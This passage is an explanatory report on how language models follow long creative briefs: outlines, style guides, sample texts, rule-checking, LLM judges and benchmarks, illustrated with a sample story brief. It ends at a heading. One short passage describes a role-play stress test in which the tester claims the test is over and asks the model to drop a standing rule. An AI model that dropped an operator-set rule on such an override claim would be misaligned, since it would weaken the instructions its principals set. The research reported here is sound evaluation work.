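# How well frontier language models follow long creative briefs: outlines, style guides and sample texts

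## What a long creative brief asks of a model

A creative brief is the set of written instructions that a writer receives before starting a piece. Publishers and game studios have long given briefs to people, and many briefs now go to language models. A long brief usually includes a target length, an outline to write from, a style guide to obey and sample texts to imitate. The finished piece has to satisfy all of these, and they make very different demands.

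An outline is an ordered list of sections, each with the events or points it must contain. It fixes what happens and when, but leaves nearly everything about the prose open. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) turned about 6,000 public-domain books into plans for training a model. A summary of events tends to lose a scene's pacing and its author's voice, so they had a model score every scene from 0 to 100 on seven properties, including pacing, dialogue and exposition, and write a separate description of each chapter's style that left out names, places and plot.

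A style guide lists rules for how the prose should read, including what to avoid. Because the rules are explicit, anyone can argue about whether a page follows them.

The model is meant to imitate the manner of a sample text but not its content, and the sample contains no instructions. From a few pages of fiction, the model has to work out which features matter, such as sentence length and the narrator's distance from the characters, and which are incidental, such as a kitchen setting. A text's voice is its recognisable manner, meaning its diction, its sentence rhythm and its narrator's stance and distance. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, sort writing requirements into content, style, format and length. Outlines and style guides fit that scheme easily, but sample texts fit it badly because the scheme is for requirements that somebody has already put into words.

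### A sample brief

Suppose a writer wants a 12,000-word story about a county bridge inspector named Dorothea Pruitt. The outline has twelve sections of about 1,000 words each. Two of its entries read:

> Section 3. Pruitt drives to the Harlan Creek bridge in sleet to look at a cracked bearing. Someone has painted over the crack in a green the county does not use. Her brother-in-law Wendell, who runs the paint crew, phones while she is under the deck, and she does not mention the paint.

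> Section 9. At the county hearing a lawyer hands Pruitt last spring's inspection report, with her signature on it. She never signed it. The back page has a smear of the green paint from Harlan Creek, and she understands that Wendell forged her name. She says nothing in the room.

The style guide has 40 rules. Four of them are enough to show the range:

> Rule 6. Never use the word "suddenly".
>
> Rule 14. Write section 7 without dialogue.
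>
> Rule 22. Use no more than one simile in any section.
>
> Rule 31. Keep the narration inside what Pruitt can see, hear or remember.

The brief ends with three 600-word samples from one author's earlier stories, about a school canteen, a funeral and a driving test. All three have dry third-person narration, long sentences that run into very short ones, and jokes that nobody in the scene notices. The rest of the brief doesn't describe any of these features. It also doesn't point out that the funeral sample has five similes, which conflicts with rule 22. A human writer would probably ask the client whether to follow the rule or the sample, but a model that has to deliver the story in one go has to guess.

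### Rules a program can check

One line of code is enough to check rule 6 or the total word count, but no code can settle rule 31. *IFDECORATOR*, a 2025 paper on training models to follow instructions, calls a requirement a hard constraint if a script can return a clear yes or no, and a soft constraint if someone has to interpret it, as with emotional tone.

The distinction is not always clear. Rule 22 contains a number, and *IFDECORATOR* treats numeric requirements as hard. But a script that counts "like" and "as" will also count "she would like a coffee", so someone still has to decide which uses are similes. Rule 14 can only partly be checked by a script, because searching section 7 for quotation marks will find most dialogue but miss any written without them.

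For the soft rules, researchers either pay people to read the text or use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's text against a rubric or checklist. Judges also make errors. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents with a library of 642 rules, separates rules that a program can check, rules that a judge can assess with a written rubric, and rules that only a person could assess. It leaves the last group, which includes aesthetic fluency, out of the scoring. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) rejects any rule whose verdict needs a language model. A judge that has to apply many rules at once may fail in the same way as the model it is grading, and a script avoids that problem. But this approach excludes every rule about meaning. That is a serious limitation for fiction, because the things these tests measure most exactly are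 the ones editors worry about least.

A model can also pass a check without the rule having any effect. If a rule bans "suddenly", for example, the model might not have used the word anyway. To account for this, *Harness-IF* also runs each task without the rule, then labels the rule as going with or against what the model does by default. It did this across nine set-ups, and at least five of them agreed on a label for only 287 of the rules. In fiction, the equivalent baseline is the model's default voice, which is how it writes when the prompt doesn't ask for another. Zierstek and colleagues describe it as prose that over-explains why characters act and resolves conflicts too directly. A rule that goes against those habits is a much better test of a style guide than one that agrees with them.

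Two measures summarize such checks. Adherence is the share of a brief's requirements that the finished text satisfies, and the perfect-response rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every requirement. A story that follows 38 of the style guide's 40 rules has 95% adherence to the guide but doesn't count as a perfect response.

### Rules for one section and rules for the whole text

Rule 14 is local, applying only to section 7, while Rule 6 applies to every sentence. A rule's scope doesn't determine whether a program can check it. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), for instance, places three requirements on chosen sections of a long text: the first word must begin with a given letter, a given keyword must appear, and the section must keep to a given theme. All three are local, but a script can check only the first two.

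Most of what an outline asks for, such as Pruitt keeping quiet about the paint, applies to a single passage and takes judgement to assess. A reader can assess the order of events only by comparing sections. The voice of the samples is the most difficult requirement, because it applies to every paragraph and no program can verify it.

A model has more chances to break a ban that covers the whole text than one that covers a single section. If it had a 98% chance of keeping "suddenly" out of each of 12 sections, and the sections were independent, its chance of keeping the word out of the whole story would be $0.98^{12}$, or about 78%. The real chance is probably somewhat higher, because the sections surely aren't independent and a model that uses the word once is probably more likely to use it again. But any ban is still harder to keep over more sections.

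*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of document-drafting task, using 784 tasks, none of them fiction. In one kind, the model gets a topic, an outline and rules that each apply to one section, such as writing the history section in German. In the other, it gets no outline, and every rule applies to the whole document. Each rule is marked pass or fail, and the score is a weighted share of passes, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

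| Model | Outline, rules for single sections | No outline, rules for the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models scored 11 to 25 points lower when the rules covered everything, even though those tasks had roughly a tenth as many rules. The broader rules may not account for the whole drop, because those tasks also had no outline. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored higher on them, most likely because the outlined tasks already had too many rules for it to follow. Still, for a capable model, rule 6 looks like a bigger risk than rule 14.

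### How the model writes the story

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 12,000-word story is about 16,000 tokens. The samples add 2,400, and the outline and rules perhaps 2,000 more.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the window covers both the request and the new output. Space is no longer tight. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives almost the same figures. The sample brief and its story would together fill about 2% of such a window, and the story would use an eighth of the maximum output. Some models also use output tokens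 for reasoning that the reader never sees, but there is enough room left that lack of space is unlikely to explain a missing section 8.

The way the text comes out is a better one. A standard model produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

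$$P(\text{text})=P(w_1)\cdot P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdot P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots P(w_n\mid w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_n$ is the last, and the tokens to the right of each bar are the ones that came earlier. For the bridge story, those earlier tokens include the brief and whatever the model has written so far. The formula has no term for changing an earlier token. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) calls this generation process irrevocable and argues that it causes errors to accumulate. Human writers move back, insert and delete, as Diab (2026) points out in *Reviser*, but a model of this kind can only follow a mistake with more text.

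Suppose the model leaves the green paint out of section 3. Pruitt still finds a crack, Wendell still phones, and the scene reads well. But six sections later, Pruitt has to recognise paint that the reader has never seen, and every way of handling this breaks another part of the brief. The model can mention the smear anyway, which makes no sense to the reader. It can add a flashback to Harlan Creek, which puts an event where the outline doesn't call for one and uses up some of the thousand words meant for the hearing. Or it can drop the smear, which leaves Pruitt with no way of knowing that Wendell forged her name.

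Diab's experiment suggests that such omissions would be hard to catch even for a model that could go back. Diab trained small models, of 100 and 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to write with a cursor that can move, insert and delete. When such a model had just typed a repeated word by mistake, it deleted the word with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87. But it rarely caught a wrong word that was plausible in its place, and a scene without the paint is plausible too. The parallel is only suggestive, because these models are tiny and the errors were single tokens rather than plot points.

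Larger models can work around the problem by planning in their hidden reasoning before they start writing, or by writing a second draft if the user asks for one. Both help only if the model notices what is missing as it plans or rereads. *GEIS* (2026), a paper on generating long articles, makes the related point that a long text needs a plan for the whole and coverage of each part the topic requires, not just more tokens.

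### Prompting and fine-tuning

A creative brief steers a model only through the text in the prompt, which is called in-context prompting. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the sample texts have no effect on what the model writes for the next user. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, for example on one author's books.

Zierstek and colleagues chose fine-tuning. They summarized each of their books at several levels, from the premise down to single scenes, and then trained a model to work in the opposite direction, from a short request to a premise, then to chapter and scene plans, and finally to the original human prose. They report that this model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. They attribute the result to companies training general assistants to be honest and direct, while novels are full of liars and unreliable narrators. If they are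 right, a brief that asks for an unusual voice has only a few pages of text to counteract the model's training. Such a brief may still work, but success with fine-tuning is not evidence that 1,800 words of samples would have the same effect.

### What can go wrong, and in which models

The model may skip a section of the outline or shrink it to a paragraph. It may also put an event in the wrong place, such as having Pruitt suspect Wendell in section 4, which leaves nothing to reveal at the hearing. Researchers measure some of these failures with a plan-following score, which rates how fully a section or chapter carries out its entry in the outline. The model may also break rules in the style guide or fail to keep to the requested voice. It may never pick up the voice, or it may drift, which means gradually moving away from the requested voice or plan as the text grows. A story can fail in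 one of these ways and be fine in the others, for example by having all twelve sections complete and in the right order but sounding nothing like the samples.

It is harder to tell how often each failure happens in the best current models, because published tests lag behind model releases. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Such rankings don't measure fiction writing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents the model as a tool for technical work, recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and lists no creative writing benchmark.

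The newest models in the October 2026 test by Goldstein and colleagues are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Ren and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the failures in those studies have probably become rarer since, but a higher version number is weak evidence of improvement. In the Goldstein test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.5, both on rules for single sections (0.94 against 0.96) and on rules for the whole text (0.66 against 0.71).

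## How adherence to a brief is measured

The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 are weighted shares of rules passed. Other writing tests give marks out of ten or ratings based on wins against other models. Nobody can convert one kind of score into another, and the same story can do well on one test and badly on another.

Suppose a model writing section 3 of the bridge story produces this paragraph:

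> The sleet had found its way under the deck, and Pruitt was holding the flashlight in her teeth when the phone rang. Wendell wanted to know if she was bringing the potatoes on Sunday. He had his feet on the desk and was peeling an orange. All at once the flashlight went out. She said she would bring the potatoes.

Rule 6 bans "suddenly". The word doesn't appear, so any reader would pass the paragraph. Rule 31 limits the narration to what Pruitt can see, hear or remember. She is under a bridge and can't see Wendell's feet or his orange, so a strict reader would fail the paragraph. A lenient reader might pass it because Pruitt has known her brother-in-law for years and could be picturing him, which the rule doesn't mention. Adherence to these two rules is therefore 50% or 100%, depending on the reader.

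Even the pass on rule 6 is a little questionable, because "all at once" means the same as "suddenly", and a client who banned the word would probably dislike the phrase too.

### Programmatic checks

A programmatic check is nearly free to run and gives the same result every time. But a check for a banned word such as "suddenly" misses synonyms such as "all at once", and it doesn't show why the model broke a rule.

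*The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026) tested nineteen models this way. The first message of a thirty-message role-play told the model to end every reply with a fixed closing line and said that no later request could lift the rule. Eight messages were traps. In message 28, EshAlora stepped out of the story, announced that the test was over and asked the model to drop the line, which thirteen models refused to do.

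EshAlora argues that a model that gave way at that point remembered the rule but chose to put the new request first. That is plausible, but the check records only that a line is missing, which could also happen if the model forgot the rule. The difference matters to someone writing a brief, because repeating a rule might help if the model forgets it but would do little if the model deliberately overrides it. The test had only twenty runs, so each model's result rests on one or two conversations.

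### Checklists

A researcher can measure adherence to rules that require judgment by giving an LLM judge a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does Pruitt keep quiet about the paint?", and counting the yes answers.

Ren and colleagues tested whether judges can recognise adherence. They took writing requests with five requirements each and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write five answers, one to the full request and the others to versions with one, two, three or four requirements removed. An answer to a request with more requirements removed should satisfy fewer of the original ones, so the correct ranking of the five is known in advance. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, scored 93.6 on a rank correlation where 100 is a perfect match, and human annotators scored 95.7. Qwen2.5-72B got the whole order right 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the annotators and 60.9% for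 a smaller judge from the same family with 7 billion parameters.

This is the best evidence in favour of LLM judges, but the faults in the test are large. A model that never received a requirement will usually ignore it completely, which is much easier to notice than a single slip in a story that otherwise keeps to one character's point of view for eleven sections.

A checklist also misses whatever nobody thought to put on it. A story can earn a yes on every question and still be dull.

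### Marks out of ten

With an absolute rubric, the judge rates how well a response meets each criterion instead of answering yes or no. WritingBench, a common example, has 1,000 writing requests in six domains. Each request has its own five criteria, and the judge scores the answer out of ten on each. In the results Ren and colleagues report, rescaled to 100, OpenAI's o3 has the highest score at 85.3, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 78.5 and GPT-4o has 75.5.

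Newer models' scores cluster near the top of the WritingBench scale. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 10,000-word stories with two different drafting methods. The two sets of stories averaged 8.95 and 9.00, but the higher-scoring set had 30% fewer contradictions per 10,000 words. The scores barely reflect this difference, which would matter to a reader.

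Lech Mazur's story benchmark applies a rubric to something closer to a creative brief. Every story must include ten required elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. One brief asks for a beacon-tower custodian, a broken crystal prism and a tone of "thistle-blown hope". In the late 2025 version, described in *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, stories are 600 to 800 words long. Seven LLM judges from different companies each score the story from 0 to 10 on eighteen questions. Eight cover craft, such as plot and prose quality, and ten cover the required elements.

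The craft questions carry 60% of the weight and the elements 40%. Each judge's marks then combine into a story score $S$ through a power mean, which pulls the result towards the weaker marks:

$$S=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{18} w_i\sqrt{x_i}\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the mark on question $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, which is 0.075 for a craft question and 0.04 for an element. If a story leaves out one required element and gets 0 for it, but earns 9 on everything else, its score is $(0.96\times 3)^2$, or about 8.3. That is roughly the average of the model in fifth place on the December 2025 leaderboard. A judge might also mark down the plot for the missing element, but the formula alone deducts only about 0.7 points for a failure to follow the brief that a client might consider serious.

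Mazur acknowledges doubts about whether LLM judges can grade craft, but argues that the element questions are easier to grade reliably. Craft and element marks correlate at 0.84, which Mazur takes as a sign that the scores measure something real. The correlation could also come from a halo effect, where a judge that gives high marks for the prose gives high marks for everything else. Only human readers could settle that. The judges also sometimes disagree. For example, one of the weakest stories got 2.5 from one judge and 8.0 from another.

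### Pairwise comparison

In April 2026, Mazur's benchmark switched its main ranking to pairwise comparison, in which a judge reads two stories written for the same ten elements and picks the better one. The reason may have been that the models' scores were very close, and pairwise comparison gives clearer results in that case. On the December 2025 leaderboard, 13 of the 23 models averaged between 8.07 and 8.51, and removing a single judge moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from seventh place to tenth.

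A statistical model turns the wins and losses into ratings. In the Bradley–Terry model, which is widely used for this, the chance that model A's story beats model B's depends on their ratings $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning. Mazur's benchmark uses Thurstone's model, an older, related model with a different curve, but in both models the prediction depends only on the gap between the ratings. Adding three points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the ratings compare models with each other but don't measure how good their stories are in absolute terms.

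This is why the research group Epoch AI stopped updating its copy of the results. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, which needs scores on a fixed scale. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page explains that pairwise ratings shift as models join or leave the pool, so a model's rating can change while its stories stay the same. Epoch therefore froze its data at the August 8, 2025 leaderboard, which covers 50 models and an earlier format with stories of 400 to 500 words. The page wrongly calls this the last release with marks out of ten; the September and November 2025 versions also used them. But those versions had new judges and longer stories, so their marks wouldn't have been comparable with the August ones.

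The trade-off is general. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) notes that pairwise methods do well at judging individual texts but often can't assign an absolute score. This is a serious gap for a creative brief, because if two versions of section 3 both leave out the paint, one of them still wins. A judge might well also prefer the paragraph with the orange to a blander one that obeys rule 31.

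### From short briefs to long ones

A high score on Mazur's benchmark is good evidence that a model can fit ten unrelated elements into a coherent page or two. Section 3 of the bridge story is a similar task because it has to include a cracked bearing, green paint and a phone call. A model that can't do this once in 700 words is unlikely to do it twelve times in a row.

Success on Mazur's benchmark is much weaker evidence that a model can follow the rest of the sample brief. A 700-word story is too short to have a section 9 that depends on a detail from thousands of words earlier. Mazur's briefs contain no sample texts to imitate, and the nearest thing to a style guide is the tone element. They also have fewer internal conflicts than real briefs, because several models propose sets of elements, others rate how well the elements in each set fit together, and the benchmark uses the set with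 the best rating. Nobody screened the brief for the bridge story this way, and its funeral sample conflicts with rule 22.

### Readers and LLM judges

Researchers check other measures against the judgments of human readers, who can report on things that no rubric lists, such as whether a joke works. The data company Surge AI, for example, collected more than 5,000 blind pairwise comparisons from people with strong records on its platform, on requests that ranged from bedtime stories to 1950s Beat poetry. Readers mostly miss details that have to be counted. Few people could read 12,000 words for pleasure and also report which sections had two similes. To assess voice, some researchers also use authorship-attribution programs, which estimate who wrote a passage.

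Human readers are also slow. At 250 words a minute, the bridge story takes 48 minutes to read and a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours. So most studies of long fiction rely on LLM judges, and it matters how often those judges agree with people.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a model picks the more upvoted of two stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to short prompts. It uses 2,480 pairs in which one story had clearly more upvotes than the other, and the stories average 550 words. The winner was always the later post, so it couldn't have won by being visible for longer, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tried, was right 73% of the time and GPT-4.1 70%. Small models that the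 researchers trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

Upvotes are a noisy measure of quality, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, because humour, timing and an author's reputation also attract them. Their follow-up experiment gives a better idea of how well the 78% result generalises. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and one of the trained judges picked the best and worst of each set. When 46 crowd workers compared the two, they preferred the story the judge had rated best only 56.4% of the time, which is surprisingly low given that the other story was its lowest-rated of the 64. The same judge also did poorly on five other collections of writing preferences, scoring within four points of chance on four of them.

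Agreement with professional evaluators is lower still. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks on texts that average about 9,200 tokens. Most of the texts are research reports and surveys, but 263 pairs are creative writing. The creative pairs come from the dataset behind *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which matches the two texts in each pair for correctness and length, so that a judge can't choose by spotting an error. Eleven professional evaluators trained for eight hours, then scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair went into the dataset only if at least two of three evaluators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least a point.

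The judges therefore compared only the clearer cases. They saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed the second time. The last column of the table shows how often a judge picked the text in the same position both times, which means it reversed its choice.

| Judge | Agreement with professionals | Contradictory verdicts after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% |
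| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% |

A judge choosing at random would score 50%. A stronger model is not reliably a better judge, as GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. A rubric barely changed the results on creative writing. It raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2%, but the other judges stayed the same or got slightly worse. On one set of research reports, though, rubrics raised average agreement from 55% to 71%. *Beyond Correctness* reports 53.9% for LLM judges across its full set of 1,800 pairs.

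The gap between LitBench's 73% and these figures probably has several causes. People wrote the LitBench stories, and Fein and colleagues noticed that the winners often had a twist or a good punchline, which a judge can spot. The pairs in LongJudgeBench are machine-written, and the judges were different models. Neither test measures whether a text followed a long brief. Judges came close to human performance on that narrower task in the experiment with dropped requirements. They seem to be much better at judging whether a text follows instructions than at judging which of two texts is better written.

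Length alone didn't make the judges worse on creative writing, and some did better on the longer pairs. But the creative texts aren't very long, with a median of about 2,200 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words. Judges could still fail on longer work, as Qwen3-Max did with a research report of about 12,000 tokens. The report spent only a few sentences on the user's question, but Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, compared with a human score of 5.87. A judge could similarly overrate a richly detailed hearing in section 9 that never mentions the smear of paint.

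### Counting contradictions in very long stories

An LLM judge can also list a story's contradictions. In ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that Wan and Chen build on, the judge reads the story once for each of five categories, such as timeline or factual detail, and has to quote the conflicting passages. A longer story has more chances to contradict itself, so the result is a density. With $E$ errors in $W$ words, the consistency error density (CED) is:

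$$\text{CED}=\frac{E}{W/10{,}000}$$

Six contradictions in the 12,000-word bridge story would give a density of 5.

This works for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, the length ConStory-Bench was designed for. In much longer stories, the judge misses too many contradictions. Wan and Chen found that the reported density for an early version of their writing system fell by roughly 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000. The writing had not improved, but the judge lists only some of the contradictions in a book, so the count grows far more slowly than the text. If the true density had stayed constant, the reported density would have fallen to about 36% of its starting value.

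One version of the measure counts only how many of nineteen error subtypes appear at least once, so it can't record more than 19 errors in any story. The density for a 100,000-word novel therefore can't go above 1.9 errors per 10,000 words, however muddled the plot is.

Wan and Chen keep the judged stretch the same size at every story length. They put a marker in the text about 10,000 words before the end, which in a 100,000-word story of 40 chapters means before the last four. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. If chapter 38 gives Pruitt a sister and chapter 3 called her an only child, the error counts, but a clash between chapters 3 and 12 doesn't. They then calculate the density by dividing the number of reported contradictions by the word count after the marker.

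With this method, the density rises as stories grow instead of falling. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing chapter by chapter from an outline and a running summary, it rose from 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words in 10,000-word stories to 10.9 at 20,000 words and 11.8 at 100,000. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 6.7 to 9.0 and then 9.4. The method itself probably causes part of the increase between 10,000 and 20,000 words. In a 10,000-word story, the window covers the whole text, including an opening that has almost nothing to contradict, while in a longer story every sentence in the window follows at least 10,000 words that it could contradict.

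The window misses errors confined to the first 90,000 words of a novel, and it works only if the judge can still connect chapter 38 to chapter 3. Wan and Chen tested that ability by planting contradictions and found no loss of recall for explicit ones across 100,000 words, though this may not hold for subtler ones. The judge also measures consistency rather than adherence. It never checks the story against the outline, so a version of the bridge story that skipped the hearing could have a density of zero.

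### Why researchers still use LLM judges

Benchmarks use language models as judges partly because of the number of judgments needed. Mazur's December 2025 leaderboard rests on about 2,800 judgments per model, for 23 models, and no panel of editors would repeat that work for every new release. A model judge also applies the same instructions to every story without getting tired.

A judge that is unreliable on individual stories can still rank models fairly well over many comparisons. Suppose people would always prefer model A's stories to model B's, and a judge agrees with them only 60% of the time, with independent errors. Over 100 pairs of stories, the judge has about a 97% chance of giving A more wins.

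That calculation depends on the errors being independent, and some of them aren't. Showing each pair of stories in both orders easily cancels a judge's preference for whichever comes first, but a taste that judges share is harder to remove. If LLM judges tend to reward the over-explained prose that language models write by default, more comparisons will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Wan and Chen raise a related concern about their own results, because their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, comes from the same family as one of the two models it graded. A consistent judge can still make this kind of error. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself less than any other judge in LongJudgeBench but agreed with the professionals only 56% of the time.

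## How many instructions a model can follow at once

Suppose a model keeps each rule in a style guide with probability $p$, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. Its chance of keeping all $N$ rules is then:

$$P(\text{all }N\text{ rules kept})=p^N$$

If a model follows each of the bridge story's 40 rules independently with probability $p=0.99$, the probability that it follows all of them is $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.67. It would therefore break at least one rule in about a third of stories.

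That calculation gives the model one chance to fail per rule, but most of the guide applies to every section. If all 40 rules applied to each of the twelve sections, the model would have 480 chances to fail. Its probability of writing the whole story without breaking a rule would be about 0.008 at $p=0.99$ and about 0.62 at $p=0.999$. The real number of chances is a little lower because rule 14 applies only to section 7. Still, the model would have to follow each rule in each section about 99.86% of the time to have a 50% chance of breaking none.

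A model with a 0.008 probability of following every instruction would make just under five slips per story, and an editor who knew where they were could fix them in a few minutes.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Some rules are much harder than others, so no single $p$ fits a whole style guide. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when it was given one instruction at a time. It included required keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95%, but it met sentence-count rules only 73% and rules for a specific character count 62%.

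As with the ban on "suddenly", a model that breaks a rule in one section is probably more likely to break it in another. In the extreme case, it would either keep a rule in every section or break it in every section. There would then be 40 chances to break a rule instead of 480, and at $p=0.99$ the probability of a clean story would rise back to 0.67. For a model whose failures are only partly linked, the probability is likely between 0.008 and 0.67.

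Failures of different rules are closer to independent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested this on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with up to 12 rules per prompt. The correlation between the failures of two rules, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together, averaged 0.067 across all pairs. The few high values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. In the bridge story, a paragraph with three similes would break rule 22 and any other rule that limits figurative language.

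The same study found that failures tend to recur across attempts. Three models answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success if any of the five answers was perfect. This raised the success rate only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent.

When failures overlap, more stories are clean than $p^N$ predicts, because the slips are concentrated in fewer stories. Conflicts between rules have the opposite effect. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs from a pool of 22 rules. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Of the rest, about 12% failed together significantly more often than expected from their separate failure rates. One model never produced a text with both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions",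 although the two rules are compatible.

Anand and Chattaraj also combined up to 20 of these rules in one prompt. The average share of rules kept fell from about 96% with one rule to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. These figures exaggerate the models' weakness because some prompts contained rules that contradict each other. When a program draws 20 rules at random from 22, about four lists in five will contain both the 50-word maximum and the 150-word minimum, which no human writer could follow together either.

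### Eighty rules in a short essay

In July 2026, Eliav ran a cleaner test of the effect of the number of rules, reported in *Prompt Design at Scale*. As part of a benchmark named VeyraBench, Eliav asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and no exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. A program checked every rule.

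Eliav wrote each list of rules as plain text, prose, a table and markdown (a simple markup for headings and bullets). Each list went into either the user's message or the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model wrote 960 essays, 20 for every combination of format, placement and number of rules. The table shows the perfect-response rate, averaged over formats and placements.

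| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, only four of the 800 essays were perfect, and with 120 or 160 none were.

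The decline is steeper than a constant $p$ would produce. Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect essay 93.8% of the time with ten rules, which implies that it kept each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. Its actual rate with 40 rules was 23.8%, which implies a $p$ of about 96.5%. The rules that Eliav added were all simple word rules, so harder rules can't explain the drop. Lack of space may be part of the reason, since the model had to fit more required words into an essay of fixed length.

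A result of 0 perfect essays out of 160 is compatible with quite high adherence. A model that followed 94% of 80 rules on average, or about 75 of them, would write a perfect essay only about once in 140 attempts.

The share of rules a model keeps can be much higher than the share of its answers that keep every rule. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, the 15 models kept an average of 41% of rules when a prompt had eight, but only 5.7% of their answers kept all eight. The rules were unusually hard, and some banned a letter of the alphabet from the whole text. GPT-5.5 did best. Across all prompts, it kept 80% of rules, and 64% of its answers kept every rule, though that second figure fell below half at seven rules.

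A longer list may not always make each rule harder to keep. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such effect in 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One part of the test sets between one and 20 requirements per task, on matters such as tone, audience and persona, and LLM judges decide whether the answer meets them. The models met between 84% and 93% of the requirements whether the list was short or long. The share of answers that met every requirement still fell, from 75.7% with one to three requirements to 28.3% with 15 to 20, much as the formula predicts. The difference from VeyraBench may come from the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had met every requirement at least once in up to eight attempts, which would have removed most conflicts.

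Reasoning before answering also helps. In the half of the test that a program scores, turning on hidden reasoning raised the perfect-response rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%. Eliav ran both Qwen models with reasoning off, so the table probably understates what they could do.

### Lists of 500 and 5,000 words

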